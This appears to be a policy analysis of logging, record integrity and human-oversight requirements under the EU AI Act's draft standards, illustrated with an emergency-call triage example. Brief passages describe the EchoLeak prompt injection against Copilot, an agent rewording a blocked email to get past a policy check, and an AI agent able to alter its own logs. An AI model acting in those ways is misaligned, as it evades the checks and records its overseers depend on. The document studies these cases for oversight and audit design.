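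Despite differences between sectors, nearly all Annex III systems use some version of a model to produce some output about a person at some time. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for automatically checking compliance with the Act, treats six fields as mandatory in every log: the system's identifier, a timestamp, an input reference, the output, an operator identifier and risk flags. The Act does not mandate these fields outside biometrics, but the list shows that a common minimum can be written. A fixed minimum plus risk-based additions would keep most of the flexibility and have caught the stroke call.

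### One emergency call, field by field

The table shows what such a minimum record might contain for that call, assuming priorities run from 1 (most urgent) to 4 (least urgent).

| Field | Value | What an investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Proposal shown 02:14:31; handler acted 02:14:35 | The order of events, and how long the handler took |
| Model version | Priority model 4.2.1; speech model 2.0.3 | Whether the assessed version was running, and which other calls it handled |
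| Input reference | Call 88213, audio and transcript | Whether the system misheard the caller or misjudged what it heard |
| Output | Priority 3 | Whether the low priority came from the system or the handler |
| Confidence | 0.91 | Whether the system signalled any doubt |
| Handler's action | Accepted | Whether the handler made a decision at all |
| Final priority | 3 | What priority the ambulance service worked to |

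With all seven fields, the investigator can play the audio, read the transcript and find the transcription error. The investigator can also see that the system proposed the low priority and that the handler accepted it after four seconds. The confidence was too high to trigger the warning, which was set to appear below 0.6. The provider can then search for other calls that the same speech model transcribed.

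The usefulness of some of these fields depends on how the provider defines them. A single timestamp would place the call in the night shift but would not show the four seconds. If the input reference led only to the audio, the investigator would have to run the speech model again and might get a different transcript. The model version is useful only if someone can show that it is correct. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, argues that the Act's duties point towards a need for model version attestation, meaning proof of which version was running, though the Act does not define a mechanism for it.

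When the output and the final priority match, as they do here (both are 3), only the handler's action shows whether a person made the decision. Software might apply its own proposal when nobody responds, and the two priorities would then match without any human decision. Since Article 14 is about whether people can oversee the system, this is probably the last field a provider should drop to save space.

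Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, state the general point formally. A policy that a machine can check needs a certain set of fields. Checking it against a log has three possible results:

verdict ∈ {comply, violate, undecidable}

If a required field is missing from every record that could help decide whether a policy was followed, the verdict is undecidable. For example, a control room might have a rule that a handler must confirm every priority of 3 or 4 before it takes effect. Checking the rule requires the final priority, the handler's action and the times. If the action field is missing, adding more records without it doesn't help. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but assessors can use it to find gaps in a log by listing the questions an investigator will have and the fields each one needs. This works even if the provider did not foresee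 the particular failure.

Even the complete record does not show who the handler was, what was on their screen, whether they were listening to the caller or reading, or how many other calls were waiting. Adding an operator identifier, as *ComplianceAtlas* does, would let an investigator see whether one person accepts everything, but it would also let a manager rank staff by speed. A call that never reached the software would have no record unless the provider had used the part of the definition that covers expected changes that do not occur.

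*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a related argument about Articles 12 and 14. A bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support oversight, because it lacks the information needed to answer the question at issue. In the emergency-call log, "accepted" after four seconds is evidence that the handler had a chance to intervene, but only weak evidence that they judged the proposal.

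### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out steps towards a goal with limited human input, typically by using a language model to call tools such as search engines, databases and messaging software. A run can take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

Suppose the emergency-call provider replaces its software with an agent that transcribes the call, looks up earlier calls from the same address, delegates translation to a second agent, checks where ambulances are and then proposes a priority. The seven-field record would still be accurate, but much of what could go wrong would now happen between the input and the output.

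Mahale found that the words "agent", "agentic" and "orchestration" do not occur in the Act's provisions on documentation and record keeping for high-risk systems. The technical documentation must describe how the components fit together in general, and Article 12 covers events over the system's lifetime, but neither requirement expressly calls for a record of how the components interacted on a particular occasion.

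#### What to record at each step

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, used the possible causes of an incident to identify the information an investigator would need. They recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component by default, including filters and the code that passes text between model and tools, along with timestamps and identifiers. They also recommend recording version details, the errors each tool returned and the tool's state before, during and after use.

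Their case study is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Public advisories described what happened but did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Investigators would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the outputs to find out. They could not distinguish the two explanations, which might call for different fixes, from a log of the final action alone.

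A log also needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct each step, beyond the fact that it took place. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the call. In another example, an agent sends an email with human approval, but the log omits that a policy check had blocked a first version and that the agent then reworded it and tried again. An auditor who sees only the last step cannot tell whether the approval was routine or the agent was trying to get round the rule.

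The two papers from 2026 differ on how much current tools record. Mahale writes that most monitoring software can recover the sequence of steps behind a decision. Nian and colleagues report that retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents are often missing or poorly represented. A provider is probably safer assuming that Nian and colleagues are right, since they looked at these gaps specifically, while Mahale makes the remark in passing. They also found that intercepting actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds, so speed does not seem to be a good reason to leave these events out of the log.

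#### Delegated tasks

When a user delegates a task to an agent, the log may not show who acted or on whose authority. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that an agent's call on behalf of a user is often indistinguishable in logs from the user's own action. In a control room, an agent's change of priority could look like a handler's. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient.

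The proposed remedies overlap a good deal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample record for a delegated task, with identifiers for the whole workflow, the task and the task that called it, plus the identities of both agents, the permissions used and the outcome. An investigator can use the link to the calling task to work back from the translation agent to the call that needed it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would add the instruction behind each action, the chain of delegation at that moment and whether anyone approved the action.

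If several companies supply the agents, each may hold only part of this chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that no single log then captures the complete decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the records coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. For the emergency-call system, that operator would probably be the provider, but it could be the ambulance service if it connected the agents itself.

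#### Why a full transcript may not show the cause

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and providers should log it because it can reveal a mistaken assumption or a plan. But as Ezell and colleagues note, written reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its result. An investigator who wants to know which step caused a bad outcome may therefore have to rerun the agent with one step changed, which is possible only if the log contains the information needed for the rerun.

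Mahale shows why with an artificial agent of four steps. Step 1 retrieves a piece of information, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 3 acts on it, copying the value 90% of the time and reversing it otherwise. Steps 0 and 2 do nothing relevant. The outcome is

*y* = 0.5 × (step 1) + 0.5 × (step 3)

In the original run, steps 1 and 3 both had the value 1, so *y* was 1. To measure a step's effect, Mahale redraws that step at random, lets the later steps run again and subtracts the original outcome from the new average. The results depend on whether the later steps get fresh random numbers or reuse the original ones:

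| Step | Effect with fresh random numbers | Effect with the original random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 (retrieves the information) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 (acts on it) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Rerunning from step 0 with fresh random numbers also redraws step 1, so the irrelevant step 0 appears to matter exactly as much as the decisive step 1. Reusing the original numbers corrects this error, but the provider can do so only if it recorded them or a key that regenerates them.

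Even this method can mislead, because in about one run in ten, step 3 reverses the retrieved value. The two halves of the formula then cancel out, so *y* is 0.5 whatever step 1 retrieves, and the measured effect of step 1 is zero. If the log includes the original random numbers, an investigator can at least recognise these runs.

Mahale derives a specification with twelve requirements from this analysis. The first four make it possible to reconstruct the sequence of steps: an identifier and order for every step, its type, its inputs and outputs, and the rule that produced the final decision. The next five make it possible to replay a step. They cover the random numbers, the probabilities the model assigned to its options, details of the software and hardware, whether each tool can safely run again, and the outside information the agent read at the time. Without a record of that information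 in the emergency-call system, an investigator who replayed the ambulance check a week later would get the ambulance positions from the day of the replay. The last three requirements cover retention, records split between companies, and the reporting of results.

Logging the key to the random numbers takes no extra resources if the provider plans for it, but nobody can add the key afterwards. The model's probabilities take the most resources to log, and Mahale expects providers to negotiate that requirement down.

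The specification is still a proposal that no provider has tried to follow, and Mahale tested the method on artificial examples. Following the specification would also be difficult for a provider that uses another company's model over the internet, because that company may not disclose its random numbers or hardware. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* proposes a more achievable approach for external components, which is to log each request, the output returned and the component's identifier or version. These logs would show which component first produced the wrong information, but they would not prove which step caused a bad priority.

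## Log format, integrity, retention and access

Suppose the emergency-call system did record the stroke call in full, and a lawyer for the man's family asks about it eighteen months later. The record helps only if somebody kept it, an outsider can read it, nobody could have changed it unnoticed, and the lawyer can obtain it.

The draft logging standards cover all of these topics, but briefly. In CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, the clauses on storage, retention, log protection and privacy together take up less than a page, since the contents page shows them and the next clause, on events to log, all starting on page 13. The enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which the European draft relies on for technical detail, had about two pages on storage and access.

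### A shared format

If all providers used the same field names, units and structure, an authority could write one program to read every emergency-call log. The ISO/IEC draft does not require this uniformity. It lists the usual parts of a log entry (a timestamp, a source identifier, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level) only as things an entry "can" include, and it mentions JSON and XML, two common formats for structured data, only as examples.

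According to VDE's summary, the draft imposes no fixed schema (a specification of which fields a record has and what values they can take). Annex A contains a sample information model, but the annex is informative, so providers can ignore it.

What the draft does require, "as applicable", is that the technical documentation specify the log's data structures. A provider can therefore invent a format as long as it describes it. Two emergency-call providers might record the same call like this:

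| Field | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-10-29T02:14:31+01:00 | 29/10/28 02:14 |
| Proposed priority | 3 (1 is most urgent) | 3 (5 is most urgent) |
| Handler's action | accepted | blank, meaning accepted |

An investigator who has the documentation can understand either record. But comparing twenty products would require twenty converters, and a mistake in one of them could make urgent calls appear minor.

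Provider B's time is also ambiguous, because the clocks in Germany and France go back that night and 02:14 happens twice. The ISO/IEC draft recommends the international date format that Provider A uses, and it also covers timestamps that omit the time zone. It requires only that precision be "appropriate for the type of the event", so an assessor would have to decide whether Provider B's whole minutes are precise enough.

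The original plan was more ambitious. The BSI proposal suggested publishing a machine-readable schema with an open-source software library, to cut costs for small companies. In October 2024 the international committee, ISO/IEC SC 42 (2024), approved a scope that referred to guidance on "a supporting information model". By the enquiry draft, that model had become an example in an annex.

Software engineers have developed their own conventions through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many monitoring tools support. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for the fields that record the model requested, the model that produced the response, the amount of text processed and each tool call. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so the names could change.

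An emergency-call provider could use these names for part of its log, but it would probably have to add its own fields for the proposed priority and the handler's action. It would also have to switch off sampling, since monitoring tools often keep only a fraction of their records to save money. A sample is enough to find a slow server, but the record of a call that a lawyer asks about might not be in it.

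### Protection against alteration

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". The ISO/IEC draft requires the organisation to identify its own requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality, and then protect the information. Its clause on security and privacy names no mechanism, but elsewhere the draft lists checks for tampering among the things that logging "can include".

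The draft AI cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, is unlikely to fill this gap. It covers attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data, and excludes conventional IT security problems, such as a database administrator secretly editing a log entry.

#### How a hash chain works

One well-established solution is a hash chain. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. The chain computes a hash for each record in turn:

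h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, H is the hash function, h(i−1) is the previous record's hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

Suppose record 500 shows that the system proposed priority 3, and someone changes the 3 to a 2. The record's hash no longer matches the stored h(500). If they also replace h(500), h(501) stops matching, because the software computed it from the old h(500). To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later hash.

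Someone with full control of the log can easily alter a record and recompute every later hash, leaving the chain consistent. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short records in seconds. The operator therefore has to store the latest hash somewhere outside its control. An outsider who holds that original hash will see that the rewritten chain ends in a different value.

| What happened to the log | Chain alone | Chain with the latest hash lodged outside |
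|---|---|---|
| Someone edited, inserted, reordered or removed a record and left the other hashes alone | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone cut off the most recent records | Misses it | Detects it for records up to the lodged hash |
| Someone changed a record and recomputed the rest | Misses it | Detects it for records up to the lodged hash |
| The system wrote a false record | Misses it | Misses it |
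| The system never wrote the record | Misses it | Misses it |

The less often the operator lodges a hash with a third party, the longer someone has to alter a record undetected. If the operator lodges one every hour on the hour, someone has about 45 minutes to rewrite the record of a call from 02:14. Lodging a hash takes little data, since a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, and it discloses nothing useful about the callers. EU law already provides for suitable third parties. Supervised trust services can issue qualified electronic timestamps, which carry a legal presumption that the date is accurate and the attached data is unchanged.

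The people running an AI system might interfere with its logs, and an AI agent with broad permissions on the servers where its logs are stored could also alter them. This is a good reason to keep logs where the logged system cannot change them.

#### Records that nobody wrote

The last row of the table is the most awkward, because the European draft defines integrity to include completeness. A chain shows that nobody removed a record after the system wrote it, but it cannot reveal an event that the system never logged, whether because of a crash, a threshold or a deliberate choice.

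Finding such gaps requires a second source. For example, the control room's telephone exchange counts calls separately. If it connected 2,740 calls to the software on Saturday and the log contains 2,739, the log is missing one, and the exchange's call times will help identify it.

A stricter design would not show a proposal until the log had stored it. That might be reasonable for a loan decision, but few people would want an emergency call delayed because a disk was full. For emergency calls, it is probably better to carry on and record the gap afterwards. The ISO/IEC draft leaves this decision to the provider, but requires the technical documentation to specify, as applicable, how the system handles failures such as an overloaded log memory.

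#### A requirement that an assessor can test

ETSI's *Require tamper-evident audit logs for administrative actions affecting managed assets*, a proposal for a draft European cybersecurity standard, is much more specific. It would require a product to log configuration changes, credential changes and other administrative actions, recording the time, the actor, the action and the object affected. The log would also need an integrity mechanism, "e.g., hash-chain or equivalent". A product would pass if it logged the required actions and its verification detected tampering.

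An assessor can do that test in an afternoon by changing one entry and running the check. But the proposal does not require the product to store the hash elsewhere, so a product could pass the test and still let an administrator rewrite the whole chain.

### Retention and data protection

Eighteen months is three times the AI Act's six-month minimum. For irreversible harm, the European draft would extend the retention period until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which is hard to convert into a fixed period. A death may be obvious within hours, but an inquest into its cause may take two years. In many calls no harm ever comes to light, so the provider has no obvious date on which it can stop keeping the logs.

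The ISO/IEC draft calls for retention policies in the documentation. According to VDE, under the draft's storage clause, providers need not keep logs indefinitely and should store long term only those required for regulatory or legal purposes. Those logs need persistent storage and secure backups.

The EU's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, shows that a law can set exact retention periods. It requires a tracing log of interventions and new versions of safety software to be kept for five years after the upload, and data on safety-related decisions by certain software-based safety systems to be kept for one year. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard on protection against corruption, covers the requirements on interventions and the tracing log.

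Assessors still need to use judgement when the manufacturer sets the retention period. Under one test in the ETSI draft, a product can pass if the retention times listed for its log records are "fit for the expected use". An assessor can check that the times are listed, but two assessors might disagree about whether ninety days is fit for that use.

#### Stored audio or a reference to it

Data protection law favours shorter retention periods. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may collect only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. Health data has extra protection. An emergency call can contain a name, an address, symptoms, and the voice of a neighbour in the room.

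A provider could copy the audio of each call into the AI system's log. At ordinary telephone quality, audio takes about 8,000 bytes a second, so a three-minute call needs 1.44 megabytes and a million such calls need 1.44 terabytes. That is nearly 3,000 times the size of a log with a 500-byte record for each call, but still affordable. The bigger problem is that control rooms usually record calls already, so the copy creates a second archive that needs access rules and deletion dates. If the provider hosts the log, a software company also holds recordings of a million emergency calls.

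Storing a reference to the recording avoids this. The log holds the call number and a hash of the recording, and the audio stays in the control room's archive. Similarly, the audit trail in ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft standard, contains identifiers and links to parts of the patient's record but no other health information. OpenTelemetry's conventions also omit prompts and outputs by default, and recommend storing sensitive content externally and recording references to it.

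The hash lets an investigator check that the recording is the one the system received. It has to match the archived version, because compressing the file later would change its hash.

A reference to a recording is useless once the recording has been deleted. If the control room deletes audio after three months, the lawyer who asks for it at eighteen months gets only a call number and the incorrect transcript. Keeping all the audio for years would solve this but reduce every other caller's privacy. A reasonable compromise would be a short standard retention period, with any complaint, death or incident report freezing both the record and the audio. In the stroke case, the family's complaint would have triggered the freeze if it arrived within the three months. Recordings of errors that nobody reports in time would still be deleted.

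#### Deleting data from a hash chain

Deletion also seems to conflict with the hash chain, since removing a record breaks it. The answer is to keep personal data outside the chain and include only a hash of it:

c(i) = H(s(i) ‖ d(i))

Here d(i) is the personal data, such as the transcript and the caller's number, and s(i) is a long random value stored with it. The chained record contains c(i). When the retention period ends, the operator deletes d(i) and s(i), and the chain still verifies because c(i) has not changed.

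The random value s(i) is necessary because an attacker can guess short data. A country has few enough telephone numbers for a computer to hash them all and find the match, but an attacker who doesn't have s(i) can't do this. The rest of the record may still count as personal data if someone can link it to the caller by other means, such as the call number, so it needs a deletion date too.

### Access

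The ISO/IEC draft has separate clauses on log access for AI users (including deployers), AI providers and third parties. VDE reports that governance schemes determine who can read, write or delete logs. The draft defines these schemes as officially adopted rules, which may come from a regulation, standard, guideline or convention. Third parties may access logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee the logs' confidentiality, integrity, availability, secure storage and eventual deletion.

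Where no outside rule determines who can see which fields, the provider and deployer have to decide this for each type of reader. To investigate the stroke call, the provider must find other calls that the same speech model transcribed, but it does not need the callers' names. A shift manager may need to know that handlers accept nearly every proposal, but not how named staff rank by speed. A market surveillance authority may need the complete record. The caller can ask for his own data under the GDPR, but that law does not cover the dead, so if he died, national law determines what his family can see.

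Nobody should be able to alter an old log entry. People who find a mistake can add a correction that refers to the original entry. Deletion should follow the retention schedule, and the log should record each deletion so that an auditor can tell routine deletion from tampering.

Authorities probably won't need a live feed. The BSI proposal reports a discussion with the European Commission's observers, which suggested that a "blackbox" could instead hold the data until someone needed it. The rules for actual black boxes are far more detailed.

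### What vehicle and flight recorders specify

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data about a car crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN body that sets international vehicle rules, fixes the data, the period, the sampling rate and the accuracy. A few of its entries look like this:

| Data | Period relative to the start of the crash | Samples per second | Accuracy or permitted values |
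|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 5 seconds before | 2 | ±1 km/h |
| Steering input | 5 seconds before | 2 | ±5% |
| Service brake | 5 seconds before | 2 | On, off |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 seconds before | 2 | Controlling, faulted, commanded off, on but not controlling |
| Forward change in velocity | Up to 250 milliseconds after | 100 | ±10% |
| Driver's seat belt | 1 second before | One reading | Fastened, not fastened |

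The cruise control entry, like the handler's action in the emergency-call log, helps an investigator distinguish what the machine did from what the person did. The regulation also requires the recorder to store any sensor failure, so that an investigator does not mistake missing data for a normal reading.

Recording starts when the car's forward or sideways velocity changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, when an airbag or similar device fires, or when a system that protects pedestrians activates. The memory must hold at least three events. If an airbag fires, the recorder locks that event so that later ones cannot overwrite it. The data must survive a loss of power and the standard frontal and side crash tests, and it must be impossible to switch the recorder off.

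To protect privacy, the regulation excludes the vehicle identification number, location, driver information, date and time. The recorder's event data also contains no audio or video. An emergency-call log can't protect privacy this way, because investigators have to link a proposal to a particular caller.

Precise rules can still leave gaps. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two briefly move together. By conservation of momentum, the car slows by 50 × 75 / 1,575, or about 2.4 km/h, well under the 8 km/h threshold. The pedestrian trigger applies only if the car has a deployable system such as a pop-up bonnet, so without one, a fatal collision might leave no record. Logging only calls with confidence below 0.6 has the same weakness, but the threshold for cars is public and anyone can dispute it.

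*UN Regulation No 160* also leaves the tools and methods for retrieving data to national and regional law. EU rules require manufacturers to protect the data against manipulation and make it available over a standardised interface. The recitals of another EU act add that, until standard protocols exist, manufacturers should tell relevant parties how to retrieve and interpret the data, and that periodic roadworthiness tests should verify the recorder's software integrity. The AI logging drafts have no equivalent periodic test, so a provider could break its logging in an update and find out only when someone asks for a record.

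#### Automated driving

Self-driving cars need a different kind of record, because the question is often whether the person or the system was driving. UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) already requires a dated and timed entry when the system switches on or off or asks the driver to take over. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new regulation requires a data storage system that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

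The working papers show how specific the discussions became. One proposed correction to the draft, listed by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) gave the UK government technical advice on which data elements the system should store.

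At a February 2026 meeting, experts working on crash recorders settled the recording interval for rollovers but not whether storage must resist fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). Under another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, recorders would store drowsiness warnings from the 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the 240 seconds before it. These warnings would provide evidence about whether the person supervising the vehicle was paying attention, which the emergency-call record lacks.

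Car suppliers argue in CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring non-essential data would raise storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create compliance bottlenecks. The objection is somewhat persuasive for images, but barely so for a timestamp that shows who was in control.

#### Flight recorders

Aviation has had decades to refine its requirements. US rules for airliners set a range, accuracy and sampling interval for each of dozens of parameters. For vertical acceleration, they require eight samples a second over a range of −3 g to +6 g. The flight data recorder must hold at least the last 25 hours of operation. ED-112A, a specification from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, requires the protected memory to survive an impact of 3,400 g lasting 6.5 milliseconds and an hour-long fire at 1,100 °C.

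Cockpit voice recorders traditionally kept only the last two hours of sound. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the aircraft landed safely, but the recorder kept running and overwrote the sound of the accident before anyone saved it. European rules already required 25 hours on newer large aircraft. The two-hour limit shows that a fixed retention period can be wrong, but also that it is easy to see which number needs changing.

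#### Why one product type is easier

Detailed rules are easier to write for one type of product because its makers measure the same things. Speed means the same thing in every car, and a crash is usually an obvious time to save the data. Approval authorities already run crash tests, so checking that the recorder survives takes little extra work. The AI logging drafts have to cover exam marking, credit scoring and border control, which share no unit of output and where a wrong decision may look normal at the time.

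Standards written for a single industry can still be unclear about what they require. ERTMS Users Group and EULYNX's *Security Logging Guideline* (2024), written for railways, labels each requirement as mandatory, optional, informative or recommended. An early clause states that a logging strategy "shall be developed" but is labelled informative, so it is unclear whether an assessor can insist on one.

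Emergency-call prioritisation varies only slightly more from case to case than car crashes do, so a standard for it could specify the priority scale, the time format, the fields and how long to keep audio. It could also include a test in which an assessor changes a record and checks that the software detects the change.

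## How a person can monitor, override or stop an AI system

A good log would show that the handler took four seconds to accept the wrong priority for the man with the stroke. Human oversight is supposed to give the handler a realistic chance to catch the mistake before the ambulance is late. The draft European standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3, the companion to the logging draft.

Under the sequence in CEN-CENELEC's contents page, providers identify risk scenarios, set a reaction timeframe, then select and document oversight measures. The page has headings but no requirement text, so the definitions and checks below are interpretations of those headings, applied to the emergency-call system.

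A scenario has to be specific enough for someone to time it. "Speech recognition fails on a bad line" is too general. In a usable version, a woman on a bad line reports that her husband is not breathing, the software transcribes that he is now breathing, and it proposes priority 3 out of 4. As with logging, the provider can plan only for scenarios it has thought of. This limits oversight less than it limits logging, because a button that changes the priority works on every call, including those nobody foresaw.

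### Reacting in time

For a person to prevent the harm, the following must hold:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

Both sides start when the system shows its proposal. The right-hand side, t(harm), ends at the last moment when a correction would still prevent the harm. That moment may come long before anyone can see the harm.

Suppose the software raises an alert when the audio is poor, and clinicians advise that the priority for the man who is not breathing must change within 60 seconds. The table compares two ways of routing the alert, using invented but plausible times in seconds.

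| Stage | Alert goes to the handler on the call | Alert goes to a shift manager |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 | 24 |
| Understand | 12 | 24 |
| Decide | 8 | 10 |
| Act | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 26 (passes) | 64 (fails) |

The handler is already talking to the caller and can ask again. The manager has to open the call and read the transcript, and may still be busy with an earlier alert. Each alert takes the manager 40 seconds. If 45 alerts an hour arrive at random, the manager is busy half the time and, by standard queueing theory, a new alert waits an average of 20 seconds before the manager looks at it.

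With no queue, the manager would deal with an alert in 44 seconds, within the 60-second limit. At 45 alerts an hour, about 39% would miss the limit. At 81 an hour, alerts would wait an average of three minutes before the manager started on them. The manager could deal with 95% of alerts in time only if no more than about seven arrived an hour.

The draft has a clause on "overload and conflict", which presumably covers this problem. Its clause on the reaction timeframe must be short, because the next two clauses start on the same page, so it may not specify whether the average response or nearly every response has to be fast enough. One assessor might accept a demonstration in an empty room. Another might play recorded calls into the system during a simulated busy shift, time each response from the log, and reach the opposite verdict on the shift manager.

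The assessor also needs to see how the provider arrived at 60 seconds, because both arrangements would pass if the provider had written five minutes in its risk file.

### Three categories of measure

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories, according to when a person gets involved.

| Category | Emergency-call example | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review: someone examines outputs after they have taken effect | A senior handler listens to a sample of yesterday's low-priority calls | How staff choose the sample, how soon they review it, and what changed as a result |
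| Alert-triggered intervention: the system calls for a person when a set condition occurs | Poor audio brings up a warning | Whether a deliberately degraded call sets off the alert, how quickly, and who receives it |
| Continuous monitoring: a person follows the operation throughout | The handler listens to the caller and compares what they hear with the proposal | How many calls or screens each person has, and how long they take to spot a planted fault |

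Alerts take little staff time, but they work only if the system can detect that something is wrong. They would not have helped the man with the stroke, but a handler who was listening might have heard his slurred speech. Continuous monitoring therefore protects better against failures that the provider did not foresee, as long as people can stay attentive.

Retrospective review comes too late to help the individual caller, but it can reveal problems that nobody can see in a single call. For example, the software might give slightly lower priorities to callers with a strong regional accent. Each proposed priority could look reasonable, and only a comparison of several hundred calls would show the pattern. The categories work best together, so a provider would need a good reason to choose only one.

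### The four intervention functions

The draft has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state. A product can support one of these functions but not another.

Disregarding an output means carrying on as if the system had never produced it. The handler ignores the proposed priority and sets one based on their own questions. An assessor could check this by taking a test call and leaving the proposal untouched. If the software applies its own priority after ten seconds without a response, ignoring the proposal has the same effect as accepting it, so the handler has no real way to disregard it.

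Overriding replaces the output with the person's own decision. The change has to reach the software that sends the ambulances as well as appear on the screen. The assessor should raise a call from priority 3 to priority 1, check the dispatch queue, and then let the transcript update to see whether a new proposal overwrites the handler's choice.

Reversal undoes an output that has already taken effect, and it is often only partly possible. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) warns that some changes to a system's surroundings are irreversible. An ambulance that has driven ten minutes towards the wrong patient can turn round, but the ten minutes are lost. A provider could list each effect of an output and how long it can still be undone, and an assessor could test a few of them.

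The last function is the stop button, or something equivalent. ISO/IEC defines a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", and counts uncertain states as unsafe, so the software has not reached a safe state if nobody can tell what it is doing after the button is pressed. Cutting the power could also be dangerous if forty waiting calls disappear from the queue. For an emergency service, a safe state probably means that proposals disappear from the screen, calls keep coming through in order of arrival, and handlers return to their written questions. The human oversight guideline from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, similarly calls for immediate deactivation alongside a business continuity plan. The assessor should press the button at peak load, when half-finished calls are most likely to get lost.

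Stopping the software in one control room leaves it running in all the others. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which deals with interrupting AI agents, discusses the Act's stop button alongside Article 20. That article requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the speech model misunderstands people with slurred speech, a handler can help one caller and a manager can protect callers in one city, but only the provider can quickly disable the model for everyone.

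People also make mistakes when they intervene. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which draws on research from psychology, law and computer science, oversight should reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI. A handler who wrongly lowers a call's priority can do as much damage as the software. A sensible design might let the handler raise a priority with one tap but require the handler to give a reason before lowering it, although raising too many calls would delay other patients.

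### When real-time intervention is infeasible

In some scenarios, no realistic arrangement of staff and alerts would let a person intervene in time. The draft covers this problem in a separate clause, headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

Whether a person can intervene in time depends on whether they can react before the harm occurs, not on how fast the system computes. If software assigns an ambulance within a millisecond but the crew needs a minute to set off, there is still time to correct the assignment.

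Suppose, though, that the provider adds a feature that automatically ends silent calls to save handlers' time. Some silent callers are hiding from an attacker or cannot speak. Once the line drops, the handler can't restore the call and the caller may be unable to ring again. The time before harm is therefore close to zero, so a reaction time of two seconds is too slow to prevent it.

The provider then has several options, roughly in order of preference:

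1. Remove the automatic action. The software marks the call as probably silent, and a handler decides whether to end it.
2. Delay the action for long enough that a person can step in. A 30-second countdown would turn an infeasible intervention into a feasible one.
3. Build in a limit that the software cannot exceed. For example, it may never end a call if it detects breathing, tapping or a key press. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) treats constraints that the system cannot override as part of the provider's job.
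4. Leave that type of call out of the system's intended purpose, and route it straight to a person.

The provider should add retrospective review to whichever option it chooses, but review alone would be a poor substitute for any of them, because it would only count the callers the feature had already cut off.

An assessor should be suspicious of claims that intervention is infeasible for "technical" reasons. In the silent-call example, it is infeasible because of a design choice that the provider could reverse in an afternoon. A good requirement would make the provider show that slower or more limited designs would not work, or would cause greater harm. In automatic emergency braking, for instance, waiting for the driver would defeat the purpose. It is unclear from the draft's heading whether the draft requires this evidence.

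### Measures left to the deployer

Providers have to leave some oversight measures to the deployer, because a software company can't, for example, draw up an ambulance service's rota. CEN-CENELEC's draft has clauses on when providers may do this, on limits to residual risk (the risk that remains after other measures), and on notifications that the deployer sets up. Strict limits would stop a provider from selling a dangerous product with an instruction to watch it carefully.

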